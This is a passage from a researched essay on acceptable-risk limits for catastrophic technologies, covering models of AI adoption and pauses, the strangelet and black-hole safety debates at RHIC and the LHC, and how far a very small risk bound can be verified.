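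Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm calls for special precautions against the worst cases. He argued that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, that catastrophes have wider social effects, and that regulators may be unable to assign probabilities to them. Unlike his principle for irreversible harm, this one can justify precautions even if nobody expects to learn anything.

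Such rules need to define "irreversible" carefully. Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. He distinguishes the option-value meaning from a second, in which a loss is irreversible because it is distinctive or even unique. Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* traces the second meaning to environmental ethics and connects it to incommensurability, the idea that some losses do not belong on the same scale as ordinary gains.

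Sunstein also warned that precautions can be irreversible. Money spent on them is gone, and people may die because a regulator held back a product they needed. In Bostrom's model, such deaths are the main harm from delaying superintelligence. A rule against irreversible harm would therefore forbid both action and delay if regulators applied it consistently.

Delay still differs from extinction because it lets people choose again later. Waiting a year means losing a year of the technology's benefits, including the chance to prevent deaths during that year, but people can then decide whether to proceed. This difference disappears if the delay itself prevents them from ever proceeding, for example because a temporary ban becomes permanent. Supporters of a pause therefore need to explain how it would end, as well as what people would learn from it.

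### Compensation, correction and learning

Extinction is irreversible in several ways, which call for different adjustments to a risk limit.

The loss is worse because nobody could compensate the victims, so the adjustment for this belongs in the size of the loss. Doubling the loss in the example from 100B to 200B lowers the limit for building at once from 0.99% to 0.50%. It also lowers the now-or-never limit from 1.96% to 0.99%, because the lack of compensation makes the loss worse whether or not waiting is possible.

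Quasi-option value arises because nobody could correct the mistake of building a technology that caused extinction or permanent disempowerment. If operators could shut down an unsafe technology soon enough to limit the loss to 10B, building immediately would be worthwhile at a risk of up to 9.1%. Quasi-option value depends on what people expect to learn by waiting, and it is zero if no useful information will arrive.

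Finally, nobody would be left to learn from extinction. The Buncefield explosion led to new safety principles that could prevent accidents at other sites, which offsets a little of the harm it did. Extinction would have no such offset, so an analyst who estimated its harm from past accidents, after allowing for what those accidents taught, would understate it. Industries also make their products safer by trial and error, which cannot work for a danger that would kill everyone the first time.

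These reasons do not always apply together. For example, permanent disempowerment might leave survivors who understood what had gone wrong but could do nothing about it. A single premium for "irreversibility" can also lead to double counting, because the estimate of the loss may already account for the lack of compensation.

### When slow adoption is best

The two-period example has one technology and one decision. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. The damage is then proportional to the technology's capability, and some of the sectors using it cannot switch back.

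If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time that does not depend on how many sectors have switched. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the probability that one is coming. In the paper's numerical example, that probability starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster and 3.3% after 40.

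A planner should let the sectors with the smallest potential damage switch first and add the others as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology improves by 2% a year, that damage would range from one to five times a sector's output, and that half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back. Their formula then gives these dates, with the remaining probability of a disaster in brackets:

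| Yearly improvement of the new technology | First sectors switch | Last sectors switch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | Year 18 (9%) | Year 43 (2.8%) |
| 3.8% | Year 9 (14%) | Year 59 (1.3%) |

Society should adopt a faster-improving technology sooner in the safest sectors but later in the most dangerous ones. Faster improvement increases the damage if the disaster occurs. It also puts a larger share of the total benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay matters less. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption falls to zero.

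Private companies would switch to a new technology too early if they bore only part of any damage it caused. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

Several changes to the model weaken or reverse their result. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the new technology's output there, faster improvement justifies faster but still gradual adoption. If regulation or other measures can prevent misuse, speeding up adoption can be best. Early adoption might also teach people about the dangers, a possibility the main model rules out.

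Another reason the model is a poor guide to extinction is that it adds up damage sector by sector, so using the technology in a tenth of the economy exposes only that tenth. But a system capable of killing everyone could do so from a single sector. Gradual adoption would then limit the harm only if it lowered the probability of the disaster or gave people time to discover the danger.

### Learning from use

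*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) centres on learning from use. A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

In an example with no discounting, AI brings a benefit of 1 per period but causes damage of 100 per period if it is harmful. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI up to a risk of 1%. If use reveals the harm and adoption is reversible, the limit rises to about 2%, because the planner risks one bad period for a chance of two good ones. The opportunity to learn doubles the tolerable risk here instead of halving it.

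If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from use makes a planner who was inclined to adopt AI more cautious, but may lead one who was inclined to reject it to try some. With the same figures, the planner should adopt AI fully only if the risk is below about 0.5%, and should start with half the economy if the risk is 1%.

Gans's argument for faster adoption concerns harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which society would survive. It applies to extinction only if using the technology produces survivable warnings informative about the fatal danger, because otherwise the first clear sign would be the catastrophe itself.

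A small trial is a compromise between waiting and general release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a regulator who can require a developer to test an algorithm on a limited group before deciding whether to allow general release. It cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example. In the model, a small trial can be surprisingly informative. With one plausible learning curve, a trial with 1% of the users needed for certainty has a 10% chance of producing useful information. But the model assumes that the harm from a trial is proportional to the number of users, which is again wrong for a system that could kill everyone during the test.

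In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning from both the use of a technology and the passage of time. The technology cannot be scaled back, and the company developing it may care too little about the harm or gain too much from success. They prove that the best guarantee against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator raises over time as evidence allows. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The proof does not determine how high the cap should be, which Koh and Sanguanmoo leave to democratic debate.

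### What a month of waiting is worth

Waiting is safe in the two-period example, but during a pause in AI development people would still use existing models, which carries some risk. Gan therefore calculates the value of a month's pause by multiplying the knowledge gained by the danger still ahead, then subtracting the risk run during that month.

In Gan's scenario, much of the benefit of a pause depends on how developers use it. If they pause at the start and move their research computing power to safety work, the first month lowers the risk of losing control from 75% to about 68%, and a full year lowers it to 15%. If all the computing power served customers during the pause instead, safety knowledge would grow less than a quarter as fast.

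Late pauses are worth less because the models already in use are more dangerous and less of the development path remains to be made safer. After about month 17 of the 18-month path, even a pause devoted to safety research adds more risk than it removes. However, a pause partway through can be better than one at the start. If the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, and half of what researchers learn early on becomes obsolete, the best time to start a year-long pause is just after month nine. Pausing then leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

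The productivity of safety research is the most important number in these calculations, and nobody has measured it. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's judgements. If safety research achieved nothing, a pause would only prolong exposure to the models that already exist.

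## Acceptable-risk bounds for particle colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, American physicists had to decide whether to delay the new machine while they learned more about the risk that it would destroy the Earth. Two groups of physicists published upper bounds on this risk based on the available evidence, and others then argued about whether those bounds were low enough.

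### The strangelet scare

In July 1999, *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner about black holes at Brookhaven's RHIC collider. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that RHIC could not credibly produce one, but he raised the possibility of a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but reporters began asking about it. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out the irony that the controversy seems to have begun when a physicist tried to calm people's fears.

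The danger would come from a negatively charged strangelet. It would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus, then capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and then absorb another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about a third of a billionth of a gram. It might eventually turn the whole planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius. If the reaction ran away, the planet would explode like a supernova.

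Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), they finished by the end of September and saw no reason to delay RHIC. Their report, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999), listed four conditions for a catastrophe and gave reasons to doubt each:

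1. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk. Vigorous searches had found no stable strange matter anywhere in the universe.
2. Small lumps would have to last long enough to reach other matter. Theory suggests that surface effects make small lumps unstable.
3. Heavy-ion collisions would have to produce such lumps. Theory suggests that they rarely would, and that RHIC would be less likely to do so than the lower-energy machines already in use.
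4. The strangelet would have to be negatively charged. Strange quarks are heavier than the others, so strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them, which would make its charge positive. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and behave like an ordinary atom.

Busza and colleagues thought these arguments were sufficient, because several independent ones would have to be wrong at once. But they also wanted evidence that relied less on theory.

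### Bounds from the Moon and from supernovae

Cosmic rays include fast-moving iron nuclei, which strike iron on the Moon's surface because the Moon has no atmosphere to stop them. Busza and colleagues estimated that about 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei had occurred there in five billion years. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei in ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets at any appreciable rate, the Moon would have been destroyed long ago.

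The comparison is weak because a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, so any strangelet it makes flies off at high speed and may break up before it stops. At RHIC, two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would collect in the gas that forms stars, and would later destroy the stars in explosions like supernovae. A typical galaxy has about five supernovae every thousand years, and Dar and colleagues assumed that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets raised this rate by half. On that basis, the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet is below 1 in 10¹⁹, and the chance that RHIC makes one in its planned ten years is below 1 in 50 million.

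The table shows the bounds for ten years of operation. The lunar figures come from the revised version of Busza and colleagues' report, and the expected deaths are based on a world population of 6 billion.

| Evidence and assumption | Bound on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron collisions at lower energies are a fair test | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
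| Moon: only nuclei as heavy as gold count, at lower energies | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon: only iron collisions at RHIC's energy count | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon: only nuclei as heavy as gold count, at RHIC's energy | No useful bound | Not limited |
| Supernovae: main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Supernovae: the Earth is destroyed slowly | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

Busza and colleagues took the first row most seriously, because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and thought iron was a reasonable substitute for gold. The supernova bound also has a gap, because it cannot rule out a strangelet that lasts long enough to start a reaction at RHIC but decays before a star could form. The revised report calls this possibility highly contrived but acknowledges that "there is no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". Kent's *Problems with empirical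 bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) examines other ways the bounds could fail and notes that these do not affect the theoretical arguments.

### The "comfortable margin of error"

Busza and colleagues' lunar bounds were ten times weaker in the first version of their report than in the later one. Two of those early bounds implied risks of up to 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 over ten years, which they described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". A risk of 1 in 10,000 would have meant 600,000 expected deaths.

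The first version also put the supernova bound "a factor of 10⁸ below the value required for the safety of RHIC". That value corresponds to about one planet-destroying strangelet in ten years, so meeting it would not make RHIC safe. Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the true risk equalled their bound, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%.

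Kent later suggested how Busza and colleagues might have gone wrong. On one of their weaker assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would then have been about e^(−10,000), so its survival rules out near-certain disaster at RHIC. But if the risk at RHIC were only 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is weak evidence against a risk of that size. The revised lunar bounds are also set at the level of risk where one strangelet would be expected. For the usual 95% confidence, they would have to be about three times weaker, so a bound of 1 in 100,000 would become roughly 1 in 33,000.

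After Kent's criticisms, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions and wrote, "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit". They still regarded the theoretical arguments as compelling. By Kent's account, the US government had authorised RHIC partly because of the original report, and he did not know of Brookhaven seeking authorisation again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the first version.

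RHIC began operating in 2000. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) reports that a later search, led by panel member Jack Sandweiss, found no strangelet candidates.

### Kent's derivation of a limit

Kent asked only whether the bounds from the Moon and supernovae would be reassuring enough without the theoretical arguments. To test a bound in this way, Kent supposes that the true risk equals it and asks whether people would still go ahead. The true risk may well be zero, so a bound that fails the test shows only that more evidence is needed. The derivation has four steps:

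1. The main supernova bound allows 120 expected deaths. For the risk to be negligible, this number must be well below one, so the probability must be well below 1 in 6 billion.
2. Kent takes the British target for radioactive waste, 1 in a million per year for the most exposed people, and reads it as forbidding a higher annual risk of killing five people. Expected deaths at that level are 0.000005 a year.
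3. For an event that kills 6 billion people, the same number of expected deaths gives a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year, which Kent rounds to 10⁻¹⁵. Kent assumes that society is averse to catastrophe, so the limit should be far below this.
4. If 10 billion people at a time live for a hundred years each over the next billion years, there will be 10¹⁷ future lives. Counting them makes the loss about 10 million times larger, so the limit should be far below 10⁻²² a year.

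The second step is the weakest. The waste policy limits individual risk, so applied directly to extinction it would allow a risk of 1 in a million per year, a billion times Kent's figure.

Perversely, Kent's reading also permits a higher risk of extinction when more people live near a waste site. The most exposed group can number a few hundred. If Kent had started with 300 people instead of five, expected deaths under the policy would have been 60 times higher, and so would the permitted risk of extinction.

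Kent can reply that regulators would care how many people are exposed, which is why they also set limits on societal risk. This is a good reason not to accept a 1 in a million risk of extinction, but it does not lead to a bound of 10⁻¹⁵. Regulators designed the British criterion line for accidents with many victims, and it permits 0.01 expected deaths a year from an accident that always kills the same number of people. That is 2,000 times more than Kent's second step permits.

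The argument from 120 expected deaths does not depend on the waste policy. Kent guesses that most people would accept no more than about ten deaths, which corresponds to a risk of 1 in 600 million over the life of the experiment. The main supernova bound is 12 times too high to guarantee a risk that small, and only the strongest lunar bound is low enough. Kent's criticism of the original reassurances is therefore sound, even if 10⁻¹⁵ is not a well-founded limit.

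### Objections to so strict a limit

Kent accepts that the objection about the benefits of research has some force against a bound of 10⁻¹⁵, though it fails against the figure of 120 deaths. RHIC might contribute to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and the chance of that may not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. It might also lead to unforeseen harm. Kent adds that benefits can justify a risk but cannot make it negligible, and that nobody had tried to justify RHIC this way.

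Critics also say that such a strict limit would stop many ordinary activities as well as colliders. Kent wants to see specific examples before accepting this, and would reconsider the policy if nobody could apply it consistently. At RHIC, further theoretical work and cautious early experiments could almost certainly have lowered the risk bounds greatly. Kent accepts that a strict limit might delay or prevent some interesting experiments. Kent's reply is more convincing for colliders, whose safety natural collisions can help to test, than for technologies with no natural counterpart.

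Others object that people have goals other than survival. Many take risks for pleasure, and perhaps humanity should not worry about tiny risks either. Kent calls this view arguable, but thinks risk policy counts deaths because avoiding them is the most widely shared concern. Basing extinction policy on something else would require a consensus that does not exist.

### The asteroid test

Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and the European laboratory CERN discussed comparing the colliders' risk with that of an asteroid impact. The chance of an asteroid 10 kilometres across hitting the Earth is about 1 in 100 million per year. Because humans might survive such an impact, Kent puts the annual risk of extinction from one between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about 1 in a billion per year or, in a stricter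 version, much smaller than that.

Kent reports that many thoughtful people find the test reasonable and as many find it irrational, and sides with the critics. Everyone now alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year. People may also be able to reduce the natural risk by deflecting asteroids. If they cut it tenfold, the test would become ten times stricter, although the collider would be no more dangerous.

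The table compares the limits with three of the RHIC bounds, spread evenly over ten years.

| Annual limit | Strongest lunar bound (2 × 10⁻¹²) | Main supernova bound (2 × 10⁻⁹) | Weakest usable lunar bound (10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (waste policy as an individual limit) | Within the limit | Within the limit | At the limit |
| 10⁻⁹ (asteroid test) | Within the limit | Twice the limit | 1,000 times the limit |
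| 10⁻¹⁵ (Kent, present lives) | 2,000 times the limit | 2 million times the limit | 1 billion times the limit |
| 10⁻²² (Kent, with future lives) | 20 billion times the limit | 2 × 10¹³ times the limit | 10¹⁶ times the limit |

### Survivors and the evidence of survival

Colliders had raised an even larger fear, that a high-energy collision might shift empty space into a state of lower energy. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In 1983, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that cosmic rays had already collided so often, and at such high energies, that they would have triggered any such change long ago.

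Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a flaw in arguments of this kind. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so observers will always find that theirs has survived, however common such disasters are. The flaw matters less for strangelets, because astronomers can see that other planets and very old stars have survived too. It still applies to a disaster that spreads at the speed of light, because nobody could see it before it reached them.

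Tegmark and Bostrom's solution uses the date the Earth formed. If natural catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe reached them. The Earth formed late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using estimates of when habitable planets form, they conclude with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place no more than about once in a billion years. They also rely on the Brookhaven report's claim that natural events would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would. Dividing by 1,000 gives a bound of 10⁻¹² a year on the risk from colliders.

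Tegmark and Bostrom call this figure "reassuringly small" but do not say what standard it has to meet. It is a thousandth of the asteroid test's limit and just within the British criterion line when that line is extended to 8 billion deaths, but it is 1,000 times Kent's limit for present lives.

### The Large Hadron Collider

The next dispute was over CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a larger machine. Dar and colleagues had warned in 1999 that their margin of safety would be about 50,000 times smaller for the LHC's planned heavy-ion experiment. Their method, applied directly, would have bounded the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over ten years, or 6 million expected deaths. They advised finding better evidence and noted that counting iron collisions would strengthen the bound by about 11 orders of magnitude.

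By 2008 the main public concern was black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how the case for safety changed. In 1999, physicists said that colliders could not make black holes. Theories with extra dimensions of space then suggested that the LHC might, and a 2003 CERN report argued that any black holes it made would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. No one had observed that radiation, so CERN later added an argument that did not depend on it. These changes are a reason to ask how far to trust a safety argument, though they do not show that the LHC was dangerous.

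Giddings and Mangano (2008) made the new argument in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They supposed that microscopic black holes never evaporate. If the black holes were charged, the Earth and the Sun would already have stopped large numbers of those produced by cosmic rays, without harm. Neutral ones could pass through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them.

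How fast a black hole would grow depends on the distance below which extra dimensions change gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would not grow significantly in the lifetime of the solar system. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. Every possible distance falls within at least one of these ranges, so no dangerous case remains. Giddings and Mangano used worst-case assumptions throughout and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

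*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's official review, relied on this work and updated the case against strangelets. Results from RHIC showed that collisions produce matter at more than a trillion degrees, in which a strangelet is extremely unlikely to form. The review also estimated that cosmic rays had carried out the equivalent of 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun. If we apply the method Busza and colleagues used for the Moon, the Earth's survival limits the risk from the whole LHC programme to about 1 in 100,000, and the Sun's survival limits it to about 1 in a billion.

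Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was "no basis for any concerns", without giving a probability of disaster or saying what probability would be acceptable. An independent panel of five physicists then examined the work. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee endorsed the conclusion in its *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, also without a numerical standard. In September 2008, CERN announced that the LHC was "perfectly safe".

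The committee warned that the white dwarf argument would need more work before anyone applied it to colliders of much higher energy. Sokolov and Pshirkov took up this work for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV* (2016). They ruled out stable charged black holes and used white dwarfs and neutron stars to constrain the other cases.

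### Posner's price for the risk

The American judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to RHIC in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a figure the Mises Institute ridiculed. The Harvard Crimson gives his estimate of the danger as 600 expected deaths, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 10 million. The experimental physicists it asked at Harvard unanimously said the calculation was wrong.

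A 1 in 10 million chance of losing $600 trillion has an expected cost of $60 million, which a research programme might plausibly be worth. But $600 trillion is only $100,000 for each person then alive. With a value of a statistical life of $10 million, the same risk would cost $6 billion. The choice of probability matters even more. At Posner's valuation of $600 trillion, the strongest lunar bound for RHIC implies a cost of $12,000 over ten years, and the weakest usable one implies $6 billion. Both figures are upper bounds on the expected cost under their assumptions, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs an estimate.

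Parson (2007) reviewed Posner's book in *The Big One* and agreed that such risks deserve more attention, but thought that Posner had developed the method thinly, applied it unevenly and avoided its fundamental problems.

### The courts and the missing limit

Wagner, whose letter had preceded the strangelet scare, also filed a suit against RHIC, which a judge in New York dismissed in 2000. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), he and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. They argued that American law required an environmental impact statement because the United States had helped pay for the machine.

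The court dismissed the case that September. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA Save the World* (2009) explains that the United States had paid about $531 million, less than 10% of the cost, and had no say in how CERN ran the LHC, so its contribution was not the "major federal action" that the law requires. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reports that an appeal court upheld the dismissal that year, finding that Wagner had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and that the US government did not control the LHC. Neither court said how large a risk of destroying the Earth would be unacceptable.

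Neither Brookhaven nor CERN adopted a numerical risk limit for its collider, and their review panels did not recommend one. Kent found almost no earlier attempt to set an acceptable risk of catastrophe for an experiment, apart from a threshold attributed to the physicist Arthur Compton for the first atomic bomb test. Kent wanted people to agree on limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in it. Wilczek sat on the Brookhaven panel that reviewed the danger he had publicised, and all four of its members had research funding from the US Department of Energy. Four of the five physicists who wrote CERN's 2008 review worked at CERN. Kent hoped for a range of carefully argued opinions that the public could debate, and did not expect everyone to agree on a single figure such as 10⁻²⁰.

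## Whether a very small risk limit can be shown to be met

A limit of 1 in 10¹⁵ per year, like the one Kent derived for colliders, is useful only if someone can tell whether a project meets it. The evidence would have to be a scientific argument, and the chance that such an argument contains a serious mistake is far larger than 1 in 10¹⁵.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report concludes that the probability of catastrophe is 1 in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

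P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The overall probability of catastrophe is the report's own figure multiplied by the chance that its argument is sound, plus the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of a flaw. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if there is one, the second term is 1 in a million.

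1. The sound case contributes 0.999 × 1 in a billion, or almost exactly 1 in a billion.
2. The flawed case contributes 1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000, or 1 in a million.
3. The total is just over 1 in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure.

A smaller probability in the report would barely lower the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano told an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. Replacing 1 in a billion with that figure would lower the total in the example by only 0.1%.

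When the report's figure is close to zero, a flaw in the report is more likely to mean that it understated the risk than that it overstated it, because almost any other value is higher. For moderate probabilities, a flaw could just as well mean that the report overstated the risk.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues look for errors in the background theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, and the calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory left out radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered, so he put the age of the Earth at only 20 to 40 million years. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test used a model that neglected reactions involving lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

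Error rates are harder to find. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had mistakes in about 11% of statistical results. Many of these were rounding or copying errors, so 11% is not the chance that a paper's conclusion is false. But even an error rate of 1 in 100,000 would be 10 billion times a limit of 1 in 10¹⁵.

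The collider RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the flaw in treating the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, replied that their replacement bound, based on the Earth's late formation, contained "a fundamental error". If disasters strike planets at a constant rate only after they form, late planets are as likely to have observers as early ones, so the Earth's late formation is no evidence about the rate. The objection is weaker for the decay of empty space to a lower energy, which would also stop planets from forming.

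### The LHC and stricter limits

Ord and colleagues calculated how low the LHC's risk would have to be to be acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths corresponds to a probability of disaster of about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw in the safety case were only 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified so low a figure and that the existing safety report should not be the final word.

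Ord and colleagues' conclusion is open to dispute, because a flaw in a safety argument does not create a danger. A disaster would still require black holes to form, fail to evaporate, stay inside the Earth and grow quickly. Some physicists might reasonably put the probability of all that well below 0.15%. But their reasons would be a further argument that others could check, which is what Ord and colleagues were asking for.

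This reply does not work for much stricter limits. The table uses an assumed 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety argument for a year's operation is flawed.

| Annual limit | Highest permissible probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million (lower HSE limit on individual risk) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion (asteroid test) | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 800 billion (extended British criterion line) | 1 in 800 million |
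| 1 in 10¹⁵ (Kent, present lives) | 1 in 1 trillion |

Nobody could support a figure of 1 in a trillion once the main reason for confidence has failed. Kent made the same point in 2000, arguing that establishing a bound requires at least as much confidence in every hypothesis behind it as in the bound itself. A single argument therefore cannot verify a limit of 1 in 10¹⁵. The true risk may still be zero, in which case the project meets the limit but nobody can show that it does.

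Critics worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects a dropped pencil to the end of the world. Not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own work, and find that even a reader who thinks the paper is 90% likely to be wrong should raise the report's figure from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million.

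### Possible remedies

Using several independent arguments is the most powerful way to guard against a flaw in any one of them. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. With four such arguments, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if all four are flawed, the remaining risk is 1 in 10¹⁵.

Real arguments are rarely so independent. If there were even a 1 in 100,000 chance that all four shared a mistake, the remaining risk would be about 1 in 100 million, ten million times the limit. Giddings and Mangano's black-hole paper argues that black holes would decay, that stable ones would be unable to shed their charge, and that stable neutral ones would have destroyed old stars. Each argument applies if the one before it fails, but the same two physicists wrote all three, so the arguments could share a mistake.

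Software engineers sometimes write several versions of a program so that one can work when another fails. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* examines whether one part of a two-part safety argument can likewise hold when the other fails. Bloomfield and Littlewood study the same question in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*. Two safety arguments can fail together, as two versions of a program can if both teams worked from the same mistaken specification.

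Replication by other researchers also helps, as does having rival teams argue for and against safety. Ord and colleagues think such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. Cutting that chance a thousandfold would lower the risk in the first example from 1 in a million to about 1 in 500 million, which is still far above Kent's limit.

Natural experiments, such as cosmic-ray collisions, let researchers rely more on observation and less on theory. But as Kent notes, data alone cannot establish a bound on the risk. Researchers must also argue that the natural event is similar enough to the artificial one, and that argument may be flawed.

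Another remedy is to put the burden of proof on the developer, as Häggström proposes for AI. This settles what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, but it does not produce better evidence. With a limit of 1 in 10¹⁵, no developer could show that it met the limit, so the rule would amount to a ban. With a looser limit, the developer would have a strong interest in finding its own argument convincing. Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test, three physicists studied whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They judged it unlikely, and the test went ahead even though their report called further work "highly desirable".

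### Humanity's survival as evidence

Humanity's survival so far is evidence about the combined risk from all natural hazards, including unknown ones. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) assume a constant extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They then rule out rates that would have made humanity's survival too improbable.

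| Length of the record | Annual risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving so long | Annual risk that gives a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, conservative date) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, older fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the annual risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and likely below 1 in 870,000.

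Humanity's survival so far is hard to use as evidence of low risk, because nobody could have observed the alternative, extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that would rule out observers occur. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of studying its own past. If that time depends on one chance event, the bounds on the extinction rate weaken by less than a factor of two, even if the event is extremely rare, because in a very dangerous world the few species that became observers would mostly have done so early and would see only a short past.

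The correction becomes severe if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop. All observers would then find a long record whatever the risk, so the record would not be evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have had about a 1 in 485 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. (The paper gives 1 in 200 million.) Anyone who accepts that much luck should also allow that science could develop unusually early. Some African communities were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

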